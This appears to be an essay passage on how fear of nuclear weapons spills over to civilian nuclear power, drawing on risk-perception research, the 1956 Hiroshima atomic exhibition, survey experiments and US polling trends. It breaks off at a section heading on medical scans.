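# How fear of a technology's military or harmful uses spreads to its civilian uses

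## What technological stigma is and how it spreads between uses

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful, often military, purposes. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and encryption can protect a bank's customers or hide a criminal's messages. Since the 1970s, psychologists and risk analysts have studied how people judge hazardous technologies, and some of that work is relevant to how fear of a harmful use affects a peaceful one.

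Most people accept an X-ray at the hospital, but many of them fear nuclear reactors. Radiation is the worry in both cases, so it cannot be the only thing that frightens people about reactors. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who helped to found this field, reports in *The perception gap* (2012) that surveys in the United States and elsewhere have consistently found this difference in attitudes. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays as more risky. Slovic attributes the public's tolerance of some risks partly to trust in the people who manage them and partly to a benefit that people can see for themselves.

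### Stigma, spillover and justified concern

Spillover is a change in attitude to one use of a technology caused by information or feelings about another use. The change may or may not be reasonable. Suppose news of a weapons test turns some people against a planned reactor. A few of them may reason that spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a government could extract for bombs. These people have justified concern, which is lower support for a civilian use because that use really does make the harmful use easier or more likely.

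Technological stigma is a mark of danger attached to a technology, place or product that leads people to shun it more than its measured risk explains. Some people, for example, may recoil from the word "nuclear" itself. If they also turn against the local hospital's nuclear medicine department, which has no part in making bombs, the result is indiscriminate backlash, meaning opposition to uses of a technology unlike the one people feared. The same person can have both a sound worry about plutonium and a vague horror of the word "nuclear", so concern and stigma are harder to tell apart in a survey than to define separately.

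### Why some hazards frighten people more than others

For *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study, Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a civic club and a group of experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did.

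The experts' ratings followed annual death counts closely, while those of lay people followed them only moderately. Lay people seem to have been thinking partly of the worst case. Respondents estimated the deaths in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, multiplying the two gave more than 10,000 deaths for almost 40% of respondents, and 100,000 or more for over a quarter. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the following year. (The comparison is a little hard on the respondents, since "prompt" leaves out later cancers.)

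The character of the hazard mattered too. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all nine scales describing a hazard's qualities: people saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They saw X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with the estimates of deaths, predicted the risk judgements of the students and League members almost perfectly. None of the nine scales predicted the experts' judgements. Because the scales overlapped, the researchers reduced them to two underlying dimensions, which later work usually calls dread (how catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary a hazard feels) and unfamiliarity.

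These ratings are old and come from particular groups of Americans, and views of reactors have changed since, as speakers noted in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022). The ratings still describe well what makes a hazard frightening, but they are less useful for understanding spillover because each respondent rated each hazard separately. They show that people's dread of X-rays and reactors differs greatly despite the physics the two share. They don't explain how fear of a bomb could make people dread reactors more.

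### Feeling as a common source of judgement

One candidate for that mechanism is the affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by the good or bad feeling it evokes. The idea came from an odd pattern in the ratings. People tend to think that risky things have little use, even though risk and benefit probably go together in reality, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. An earlier study by Alhakami and Slovic had linked this pattern to how much people liked the thing they were rating. But its data also fitted another explanation, that people deliberately subtract risk from benefit and report the net figure on both scales.

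Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to separate the explanations. If people use feeling as a shortcut, they should rely on it more when they are hurried. In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, and about half of the students had a 5.2-second time limit. The average correlation between an item's judged risk and its judged benefit was −0.12 without the limit and −0.37 with it. For nuclear power plants, it went from −0.07 to −0.30. This support is modest, because the difference between the groups only approached significance when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead.

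The second experiment is more directly relevant to spillover. A little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit. After reading about nuclear power's nearly unlimited supply and independence from imported oil, students gave it a lower average risk rating, even though the text didn't mention safety. Another text described the good safety record of reactors and made no claim about benefits. It lowered judged risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised judged benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

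These are average shifts, and many individuals' ratings did not change. Of 657 attempts to change a judgement, half moved the targeted rating in the intended direction. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time. Texts that played down the benefits of nuclear power and of preservatives failed to raise their judged risk. However, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* later replicated the main result, finding the same strong inverse relationship between judged risk and judged benefit in two studies with larger statistical power.

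Finucane and colleagues tested how people judge the risk and benefit of a single technology. Spillover also requires two uses of a technology to draw on the same feelings, which their theory allows. They suppose that people carry images tagged with good and bad feelings and draw on all of them when they need a quick verdict. If the word "nuclear" calls up a mushroom cloud, the feelings attached to the cloud should both raise the judged risk of a nuclear power station and lower its judged benefit. The experiment came close to testing this, but its text on the dangers of nuclear power covered mining hazards, waste and Chernobyl before ending with the possible use of plutonium in weapons, so nobody can tell what the weapons contributed.

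### How a signal grows on its way through society

Few people experience a reactor accident or a weapons test directly. Most hear about it through many intermediaries. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) borrows from communications theory the idea that each transmitter strengthens, weakens or rewrites a signal before sending it on. The signal starts with an accident or a report of one. Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends are then "amplification stations". At each station, people filter the information, interpret it, draw inferences using mental shortcuts, attach values to it and compare their interpretation with that of their own group. They then decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.

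Kasperson and colleagues identified four features of information that may amplify the signal: its volume, open dispute among experts, drama, and the associations of particular words. Their example of an association is "mushroom clouds" for nuclear energy, an image of the weapon that people now also associate with the power industry.

People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations, and other people react to those. Kasperson and colleagues compare this to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company, then its industry and sometimes other industries. They list lower public acceptance of other technologies among the possible effects. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese, because of bacteria. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide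 consumption of the cheese, including theirs, dropped by over a quarter. Kasperson and colleagues also suggest that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania "may even have increased" public concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. That would be spillover between technologies, but they give no measurement of it.

Kasperson and colleagues called their framework fledgling and left open whether it could ever predict which events would cause an uproar. It has so many stations and steps that it can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact. They also refused to divide risk into "true" and "distorted", partly because public alarm can draw attention to harms that a technical estimate leaves out. This is in tension with the idea of stigma, which needs a measured risk to compare behaviour with. The two are compatible if the measured risk is treated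 as a benchmark that may be wrong.

### Marked places and products

The Greeks used "stigma" for a mark on a person that signified disgrace (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999, *Coping with Stigma*). In a 1995 article, *Technological Stigma*, Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic applied the word to technologies, places and products. By their definition, which Ramana (2011) quotes in *Nuclear power and the public*, people shun a stigmatized thing both because it is dangerous and because it "overturns or destroys a positive condition," meaning that something that was good, or ought to be, has become tainted. A chainsaw, for example, is dangerous but not stigmatized. Cucumbers from Fukushima had a good reputation for decades, but Ramana reports that after the 2011 reactor accident, growers in the region could not sell vegetables even from areas where the government had imposed no ban.

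Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in an earlier draft of *Coping with Stigma*, explain how stigma forms in terms close to the affect heuristic. People attach feelings to images through experience and, far more often, news coverage, and bad feelings about an image prompt them to keep away. The evidence comes from research on Yucca Mountain, the proposed store for American nuclear waste in Nevada. Researchers asked people what came to mind when they thought of a city and had them rate each image from −2 to +2. One respondent's images of San Diego included "good beaches" and "zoo" and totalled 10, while those of Los Angeles included "smoggy" and "dirty" and totalled −9. These totals predicted where people said they would like to live, work and take holidays and, in one study, the holidays they actually took over the next 18 months.

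Nevada had also been the site of nuclear weapons tests, and a modest share of the images people associated with the state were nuclear. Those who mentioned such images were much less keen to go there on holiday. A military use seems to have put people off a tourist destination, although this is a correlation, and people who already disliked Nevada may have been more likely to think of the bomb.

Researchers dispute whether such feelings cost a region money. Metz argued that the fears people reported near nuclear sites had no visible effect on where they lived or on local economies. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, replied that growth in Las Vegas proves little without an estimate of how fast the city would have grown otherwise, and that many people cannot move away from what they fear. This is fair, but they had no such estimate either, and they conceded that the Nevada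 research had never forecast a specific loss. Their evidence of losses from stigmatized products is stronger. In 1989 the American network CBS reported that Alar, a chemical used by apple growers, could cause cancer. Apple revenues fell by over $100 million, roughly a tenth.

Some stigma is deserved. Kunreuther and Slovic give the example of a restaurant with poor hygiene, where the threat of losing customers protects everyone. They found British beef, which consumers abandoned in the 1990s for fear of a fatal brain disease, harder to classify. In 1999 they thought the science could not yet settle whether the response was a public health triumph or a destructive panic. Researchers have since tied the human disease to infected beef, so the fear had a real basis, even if its scale is debatable. Calling it undeserved stigma at the time would have been at least partly wrong.

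### When one use affects the judgement of another

According to research on memory and judgement, one object affects what people think of another only if it comes to mind at the moment of judgement and seems informative about the other object. Psychologists call these conditions accessibility and diagnosticity.

Dramatic events and heavy news coverage help meet the first condition. Kasperson and colleagues note that heavy coverage revives memories of earlier accidents and stirs latent fears, whether or not the reports are accurate. A shared name presumably has some of the same effect. Their idea of "signal value" helps explain the second condition. A train wreck may kill many people but change few opinions about trains, because people think they understand trains. A small mishap in a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause much more alarm, because people take it as evidence that the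 experts do not understand or control the hazard and that worse may follow.

A patient waiting for a radiology scan may never think of reactors, or may think of them but consider them irrelevant because the machine is familiar, a doctor ordered the scan and nobody has heard of a scanner melting down. Either is enough to block spillover. With a power station, the thought of a bomb comes more easily and seems more relevant, and it partly is relevant because reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Justified concern and stigma both require people to treat the weapon as informative about the civilian use, but it is actually informative only when the concern is justified.

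Spillover can also reduce fear. Someone who thinks of the bomb and decides that a hospital scanner is a different kind of thing may find the scanner mild by comparison. Conversely, Ramana suggests that promoting new reactor designs for their added safety features may make people distrust the older reactors that lack them.

### Measuring spillover

A survey experiment is the cleanest way to measure spillover. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read either a message about the weapon or a neutral text, then ask everyone about both the weapon and the civilian use. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. The figures below are invented and use a seven-point scale of approval.

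| Invented example | Weapon | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval after neutral text | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Average approval after message about the weapon | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Effect of the message | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Dividing the effect on the civilian use by the effect on the weapon gives a spillover ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. For each point that the message lowers approval of the weapon, it lowers approval of the civilian use by 0.4 points. A ratio of 0 would mean that approval of the civilian use did not change, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it fell as much as approval of the weapon. A negative ratio would mean that the two moved in opposite directions, as in the yardstick case.

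The ratio measures how much a change of mind about the weapon carries over to the civilian use only if the message affects views of the civilian use in no other way. A text that mixes bombs with reactor accidents does not meet this condition, because the accidents can change views of nuclear power directly. The estimates are also imprecise: with 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the civilian effect runs from about −0.39 to −0.01, which barely excludes zero. If the errors in the two effects are independent, the interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0 to 0.8. A small survey can easily miss a spillover of this size.

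People who dislike a weapon usually dislike the related civilian use too, but this correlation proves little about whether stigma spreads from one to the other. Trust in government, or a general liking for technology, can shape both attitudes. Suppose each attitude is the sum of a person's general trust and a separate part unrelated to anything else, and all these parts vary equally. The two attitudes will then correlate at 0.5 without any spillover, and a message that changed only the separate part of the weapon attitude would not change the attitude toward the civilian use. Influence may also run the other way, from a dislike of reactors to a dislike of bombs. Randomly assigning people to read a message about the weapon deals with both problems, because chance, rather than their existing attitudes, decides who reads it.

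The ratio is unreliable when the message hardly changes views of the weapon. If the effects are −0.05 on the weapon and −0.04 on the civilian use, the ratio is 0.8, twice that of the first example, though the civilian effect is a fifth as large. With the same sample, the weapon effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.24 to +0.14. If it were −0.01, the ratio would be 4, and if it were +0.01, the ratio would be −4.

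Researchers can also miss spillover when a message has almost no effect on ratings of the weapon. If respondents already give the weapon the lowest score on the scale, no message can lower that score, but a reminder that the weapon exists may still reduce support for the civilian use. Researchers should therefore report both effects in scale points, with margins of error, and treat the ratio between them as supplementary.

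None of these figures separates stigma from justified concern. To do that, the researchers need to vary the real link between the uses, for instance by truthfully telling some respondents that inspectors would detect any diversion of reactor fuel to weapons. This should reduce that group's concern about diversion but not a horror of the word "nuclear". The researchers can also ask about hospital scans. Worry about plutonium is no reason to oppose a scan, so a fall in approval of scans would point to indiscriminate backlash.

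## Nuclear power and the bomb

Nuclear power is where we would most expect fear of a weapon to spread to a peaceful use. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, more than a decade before American reactors began supplying the electricity grid in the late 1950s. The two technologies share a name and a raw material, and for much of their history the same government agencies were responsible for both.

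### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union first tested a hydrogen bomb, President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the United Nations General Assembly. In the speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), he pledged that the United States would help to "solve the fearful atomic dilemma" and find a way to devote human inventiveness to life instead of death. He proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of the atom, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The proposal was also strategic, since technical help with reactors could win support from countries that the Soviet Union was trying to win over.

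Eisenhower presented the reactor as the bomb's opposite, which kept the bomb in people's minds and relied on them not to judge power stations by it. That separation was hard to defend on technical grounds. *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (National Academies, 2023) quotes David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who described research on the two uses as "virtually an identical process: two sides of the same coin."

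### The exhibition in Hiroshima

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll exposed the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, to radiation. Millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. American officials feared that the anger would turn against the United States. E.G. Erskine, an adviser to the National Security Council, proposed building a reactor in Japan as part of "a vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy." *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012) describes how this campaign reached Hiroshima.

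In January 1955 Sidney Yates, an American congressman, suggested giving Hiroshima a reactor. The city's mayor, Hamai Shinzō, said that this would comfort the souls of the dead. The local branch of Gensuikyō, a national campaign against atomic and hydrogen bombs, opposed the idea. Its members worried most that the reactor might serve military purposes or become a target in a future war, and worried less about radiation. The Eisenhower administration never backed the proposal, so it lapsed. The US Information Agency was preparing a touring exhibition on peaceful uses of atomic energy at the time, and at first it ruled out Hiroshima because people might associate the exhibition too closely with the bomb.

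The agency later changed its mind, and on 27 May 1956 the exhibition opened in the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum. To make room, the city removed more than two thousand objects documenting the bombing. Some residents were outraged, and one survivor complained that the energy that had destroyed the city was now driving out its "most sacred relics." About 110,000 people still visited in 22 days, according to *Peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2011), a retrospective by the local newspaper Chugoku Shimbun. They saw a full-scale model of an experimental reactor and used mechanical hands, designed for handling dangerous materials, to write "peace" with a brush. The official brochure did not mention the atomic bomb.

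Zwigenberg concludes that most survivors accepted nuclear power, at least in principle. A group of women who had gone to the United States for plastic surgery on their injuries wrote that they had been anxious beforehand but now understood that atomic power could help mankind. A merchant who had lost his parents and children in the bombing donated a television set as a prize for the tour's millionth visitor. When survivors formed a national organisation, Hidankyō, a few months later, it endorsed nuclear energy.

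Some people saw the bombing as a reason to want reactors. The physicist Taketani Mitsuo argued that the Japanese, as victims of atomic warfare, had the greatest moral right to research atomic power and that other nations owed them help. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Evolution of the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2* attributes some of the support to people's desire to find meaning in the deaths of loved ones. In later work, Zwigenberg puts more weight on the atom's appeal as a symbol of modern life in a country where most people were still poor.

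This evidence does not measure the city's opinion as a poll would. Organised groups made up most of the visitors. The *Chugoku Shimbun* was a sponsor, and Takashi Hiraoka, who worked there in 1956 and later became mayor, remembered its coverage as entirely positive. Hidankyō, an organisation of bomb survivors, was campaigning for compensation and could not risk alienating the conservative politicians who backed nuclear power. Some people had doubts, including the peace campaigner Moritaki Ichirō, who asked what would happen to the radioactive waste. But Hidankyō endorsed reactors only eleven years after the bombing, and whatever its tactical reasons, this suggests that being bombed is not enough to make people reject them.

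The peace movement came to oppose nuclear power later. Gensuikin, which had split from Gensuikyō, adopted the slogan "No nuclear power" in 1971. Moritaki, who had spoken in favour of atomic power in August 1956, rejected all uses of the atom in 1975. Many survivors stayed out of the movement against nuclear power even after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The Fukushima accident in 2011, 66 years after the bomb, persuaded Hiraoka, who said he no longer saw any difference between the threat from radioactive materials in military and peaceful uses.

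### Images older than the bomb

People's feelings about reactors may predate the bomb. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traced them to much older ideas about transmutation, the passage through destruction to rebirth. In the early twentieth century, people attached these ideas to radioactivity, which had recently been discovered. Popular images of the atom were both terrible and wonderful before anyone had deliberately split one. They included mad scientists, weapons that could destroy the world, and "uncanny rays that brought hideous death or miraculous new life."

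Weart's history complicates the idea that fear of the bomb spread to reactors. If both fears grew out of an older fear of radioactivity, they can resemble each other without one having caused the other. In the 1991 article *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman accept his account but ask why the hopeful half of the imagery he describes had almost disappeared by the time they surveyed Americans. They think the likely reason is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which tied the frightening images to real events.

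Their own evidence comes from telephone surveys about the proposed waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Interviewers asked 3,334 people, in a national sample and in Nevada, Southern California and Phoenix, for the first thoughts or images that came to mind when they heard "underground nuclear waste repository." Each person could give up to six answers, and together they gave exactly 10,000. More than 56% of the answers fell into two categories that the researchers named negative consequences and negative concepts. The most common answers were "dangerous" (539), "danger" (378), "death" (306) and "pollution" (276). Only 37 answers were "safe," and hardly anyone mentioned electricity.

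Only 232 of the 10,000 answers, about 2.3%, concerned war, annihilation, weapons or the military. If the bomb was behind the public's horror of nuclear waste, few people named it. Slovic and his co-authors argue that the bomb's influence is less direct. When earlier researchers asked people to describe a typical reactor accident, the descriptions resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war, and another team had found that people's images of nuclear war were much like these images of the repository. This is suggestive, but people might use words like "death" and "danger" about any lethal hazard. To trace the overlap to the bomb, one would need to know that people's images of, say, a chemical dump were different.

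The surveys also included a question about how far from various facilities respondents would want to live. The median respondent wanted to live at least 200 miles from a nuclear waste repository, twice as far as from a chemical-waste landfill, so nuclear waste does seem especially repellent. But respondents would accept a nuclear power station at between an eighth and a third of the repository's distance, in the same range as oil refineries and pesticide factories. The word "nuclear" cannot explain that difference, since it applies to both facilities.

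People's first associations also depend on what researchers ask about. *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) reviews fifty years of research on American opinion for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. It reports that in a 2015 study, "war" and "bomb" were among the most frequent associations with nuclear energy. The bomb therefore seems much easier to call to mind from "nuclear energy" than from "nuclear waste repository," where the waste itself is enough to worry people.

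### Experiments on weapons and reactors

Researchers need experiments, rather than word associations, to learn whether changing people's minds about weapons also changes their minds about reactors. Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, ran two in the United States. The first, with a nationally representative sample of 904 people, confirmed that attitudes to civilian and military nuclear technology are related. The second, with 1,003 people, found that persuasive information about each technology affected opinion of the other. Baron and Herzog suggest that attitudes to weapons "may even drive" attitudes to nuclear energy.

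This is the most direct evidence of spillover in the nuclear case. The spillover goes both ways, so a message about reactors can also change what people think of weapons. That fits the affect heuristic, because the same general feeling about anything nuclear would influence both judgements.

Baron and Herzog describe the second experiment as exploratory, so its results need replicating before anyone relies on them heavily. Such an experiment also measures only the effect of one more message on people who have known about the bomb all their lives. An advocate of nuclear power wants to know how much of the existing opposition comes from that lifelong knowledge, which no experiment can measure because none can remove the knowledge.

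In a working paper, *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, Baron (2022) returned to the question with a more formal method. "Dynamic constraint" is the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 term for the way a change in one of a person's beliefs changes another. Some later researchers doubted that experiments could measure this even in principle. Baron drew causal diagrams of the possible relations between attitudes toward nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and argued that the doubts were excessive. He then ran an experiment in several stages, adapting it as he went, and again found that the two attitudes are tightly linked and that messages about either technology can affect views of the other. The agreement between the two papers is reassuring, although they share an author and a country.

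Baron also used the diagrams to explain past campaigns, in which both sides tried to change how closely the public associated nuclear weapons with reactors. A campaigner can try to change either people's opinion of weapons or the spillover ratio described in the previous section. Suppose that a news story lowers approval of weapons by 0.5 points. With a ratio of 0.4, approval of reactors falls by 0.2 points. If a campaign has first lowered the ratio to 0.1, the same story reduces approval of reactors by only 0.05 points. Atoms for Peace tried to lower the ratio, and opponents who stress that reactors make plutonium are trying to raise it again.

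Nuclear power's association with the military does not always reduce support for it. The National Academies note that American conservatives have traditionally supported nuclear power partly because they connect it with the military and other institutions they trust. Weakening the link between military and civilian uses might lower their support for reactors. An average spillover near zero could therefore hide sizeable positive and negative effects that cancel out.

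### What happens when the name disappears

In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much dread of nuclear power reduces support for it. They asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve carbon dioxide emissions, choosing from six sources. Everyone saw figures for each source's emissions and health risks, but only a random half saw the sources' names, such as "solar," "natural gas" and "nuclear." According to Dove and Clark's *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, both groups also saw how many people had died in each technology's worst accident, so those without names were not judging the sources by average risk alone.

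Respondents without the names gave nuclear power about 26% of the electricity supply, and those with the names gave it about 19%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points before rounding. In the United States in 2050, that difference would equal the output of roughly 40 large reactors.

Abdulla and colleagues also express the result as 40% less nuclear generation than people would have chosen without the dread, a figure that has been widely quoted. It is hard to reconcile with the shares, since a fall from 26% to 19% is about a quarter, and even the rise from 19% to 26% is only a little over a third. The 6.6-point difference is safer to quote.

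Dread probably does not explain all of the 6.6 points. The name "nuclear" brings the bomb to mind, but it also identifies a source that produces long-lived waste, has expensive plants and may help to spread weapons. Figures for deaths and illness leave all of this out, so a respondent who chose less nuclear power after seeing the name may have been using relevant information. The other names matter too, because the shares have to add up to 100%. If people give solar a bigger share because they like the word, they have to give other sources less. So the experiment gives a good estimate of how the full set of names changes nuclear power's share, but it probably overestimates the effect of dread and cannot isolate the effect of the bomb.

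### Accidents, waste, cost and distrust

The existence of nuclear weapons is a poor explanation for why American support for nuclear power fell when it did, because the weapons were there throughout. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that 70–80% of Americans supported nuclear energy until 1977–78 and that some surveys in the mid-to-late 1980s found less than 40% in favour. The early figure may be on the high side. They also cite mid-1970s support of 65% among men and 46% among women, an average of about 55%, so the results depend heavily on the question asked. But support clearly fell.

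Accidents, the usual explanation for public opposition to nuclear power, probably deepened declines in support that had begun for other reasons. The National Academies describe opposition rising after Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and opinion gradually returning to an even split some years after each. De Kirby and Nordhaus are less convinced that accidents explain the opposition, because support had already fallen by 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island and was also falling before Fukushima. One historical analysis found that changes in the polls after Chernobyl were indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation.

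One of those reasons may be the price of energy. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite Gupta and colleagues' analysis of nearly half a century of polls, in which worry about energy security explained about as much of the variation in support as the three accidents together. More people want reactors when fuel is scarce and expensive. In the 1980s, oil prices fell and reactor construction costs rose, which weakened the case for new plants regardless of fear.

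Opponents of nuclear power worry more about waste than about accidents, at least when pollsters give them a list of concerns. In a 2016 University of Texas poll, "nuclear waste storage" and the effects of radiation on the respondent's community each ranked more than 10 points above a "power plant meltdown" as opponents' greatest concern.

Cost can also stop reactors from being built, even where the public likes them. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019), reporting on the study by Abdulla and colleagues, argued that the industry's main obstacles at the time were the huge cost of new reactors and competition from cheap gas and renewables, not public fear. That seems right as an account of why American companies were not building. But opposition contributes to these financial problems. A fight over a site causes expensive delays, and the National Academies point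 out that a controversial reputation makes it harder for a technology to attract investors.

Distrust has the strongest connection with the bomb. The Department of Energy, which was in charge of the Yucca Mountain project, also ran the factories that made America's nuclear weapons. For decades those factories had leaked radioactive waste, and in 1991 the expected cost of cleaning up was more than $150 billion over 30 years. About 68% of respondents in the national survey disagreed that the department could be trusted to disclose accidents or serious problems promptly and fully. The longer version of the study, Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*, includes figures on how distrust relates to voting intentions:

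| Nevadans' view: the department can be trusted to disclose problems | Would vote against the repository |
|---|---|
| Disagree | about 85–90% |
| Somewhat agree | 65.1% |
| Strongly agree | 33.3% |

These figures are correlations, and people who already hated the project may have rated the department as less trustworthy for proposing it. But if distrust did cause some of the opposition, the weapons programme harmed a civilian project for reasons that had little to do with fear of nuclear explosions. Nevadans had seen how the department handled waste from bombs and expected it to handle waste from power stations the same way. This spillover was a reasonable inference from the department's record, but it does not count as justified concern in the sense used here, because nobody was saying that the repository would make nuclear weapons easier to build.

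Based on this evidence, I think the bomb was a background cause. It helped create a high level of dread and distrust, which accidents, waste disputes and energy prices then acted on.

### When worry about weapons is justified

Some people oppose nuclear power because they think it helps countries build nuclear weapons. This concern has merit, and it is strongest for the plants that make and process reactor fuel.

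Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, with about 140 atoms for each atom of uranium-235, and an enrichment plant works by removing it. Typical reactor fuel is about 4% uranium-235, which leaves 24 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Weapons usually need about 90%, or one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Most of the removal therefore happens before the uranium is ready for a reactor. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, a plant that has reached 4% has already done about three-quarters of the work of reaching 90%, and the same centrifuges can do the rest.

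Plutonium offers a second path to a bomb. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically from the spent fuel. India used plutonium obtained this way in its first nuclear test, in May 1974. It came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The campaigners in Hiroshima had reason to worry in 1955 that a donated reactor might serve military ends.

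CIRUS, however, was a research reactor, not a power station. About thirty countries generate nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons, so nuclear power does not automatically lead to weapons. A country that buys its fuel abroad and has no reprocessing plant would struggle to build a weapon in secret, particularly under international inspection. The concern also depends on where the reactor is. A new power station in Ohio would not significantly increase the United States' ability to make nuclear weapons, since the country already has thousands of them.

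Even there, a small link remains. The National Academies point to suppliers that serve both civilian and naval reactors, and to retired naval personnel who take jobs in the power industry. They also cite research by Stirling and Johnstone, which found that the United Kingdom's civil and military nuclear industries are closely tied because the weapons and submarine programmes need a steady supply of skilled workers. Someone who opposes nuclear weapons could reasonably hold this against British reactors, though it is a weaker objection than one based on India's diversion of plutonium.

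Other fears that connect reactors with bombs have no such basis. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% cannot explode like a nuclear weapon, even in the worst accident, though an accident can spread radioactive material over a wide area. People who imagine a mushroom cloud over a failed power station are applying an image of nuclear weapons to reactors. A general survey question about support for nuclear power doesn't distinguish these people from those worried about enrichment plants, so polls are a poor measure of how much of the opposition is stigma.

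### The recovery of support

Americans were evenly divided over nuclear power in 2019, when both Gallup and the Pew Research Center found 49% in favour and 49% against. Support has since grown. The three poll series below use somewhat different questions, and the organisations that run them have different interests.

| Pollster | What respondents favoured | Earlier result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
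| Gallup | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 49% (2019) | 61% (2025) |
| Pew | Building more nuclear power plants | 43% (2020) | 59% (2025) |
| Bisconti Research | Using nuclear energy for electricity | about half (1983) | about three-quarters (2026) |

Gallup pays for its own annual energy poll, and Pew is a nonprofit funded mainly by a charitable trust. Bisconti Research (2026) has long polled for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's main advocacy group. Its May 2026 survey of 1,016 people found the highest support for nuclear power since the series began. The National Academies note that the industry's polls have almost always shown more support than opposition, even in years when other pollsters found an even split.

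The wording may be part of the reason. Questions that mention electricity get more favourable answers, and de Kirby and Nordhaus suggest that the word reminds people of a benefit and makes them less likely to confuse nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. Mentioning electricity would then be a small, easy way to reduce spillover. But wording cannot explain the gap between Bisconti and Gallup, because Gallup has asked almost the same question and found less support. The difference probably comes from the sample or from the questions that respondents answer first. Gallup and Pew are the better guides to the level of support, and all three show that it has risen.

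The rise in American support for nuclear power is evidence against the view that the bomb permanently tainted it. The rise is also hard to reconcile with any theory in which fear of weapons spreads automatically to reactors, because it continued in the years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. The war also raised energy prices, which tends to increase support for nuclear power, so the threats may have reduced support by less than the higher prices increased it.

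Support for nuclear power can recover even while people still dread it. In a 2016 repeat of the classic 1978 study of risk perception, participants rated the risks of nuclear power as much less unknown than the original participants had, but still gave it high ratings for dread. People weigh that dread against the benefits they expect, and a large meta-analysis found that perceived benefits and costs predict acceptance of nuclear power better than perceived risks do. Concern about the climate and energy supplies has given people more reasons to accept nuclear power despite their dread.

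Many of these opinions are also weakly held. In one survey, nearly 20% of those who said they opposed nuclear energy later said they wanted the country to rely on it more. Such opinions can change quickly in either direction. The National Academies also warn that support for a hypothetical plant does not necessarily make it easier to find a site for a real one.

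## Medical scans and irradiated food

The worry that reactors help countries build bombs has some basis, but MRI scanners and machines that irradiate pork to kill parasites are no use for making bombs. Both technologies still reached the public with words that people associate with nuclear weapons. Hospitals and patients accepted the scanners, and the word "nuclear" was dropped from their name in the process. Irradiated food has been legal for decades but is still hard to find.

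### How the scan lost a word

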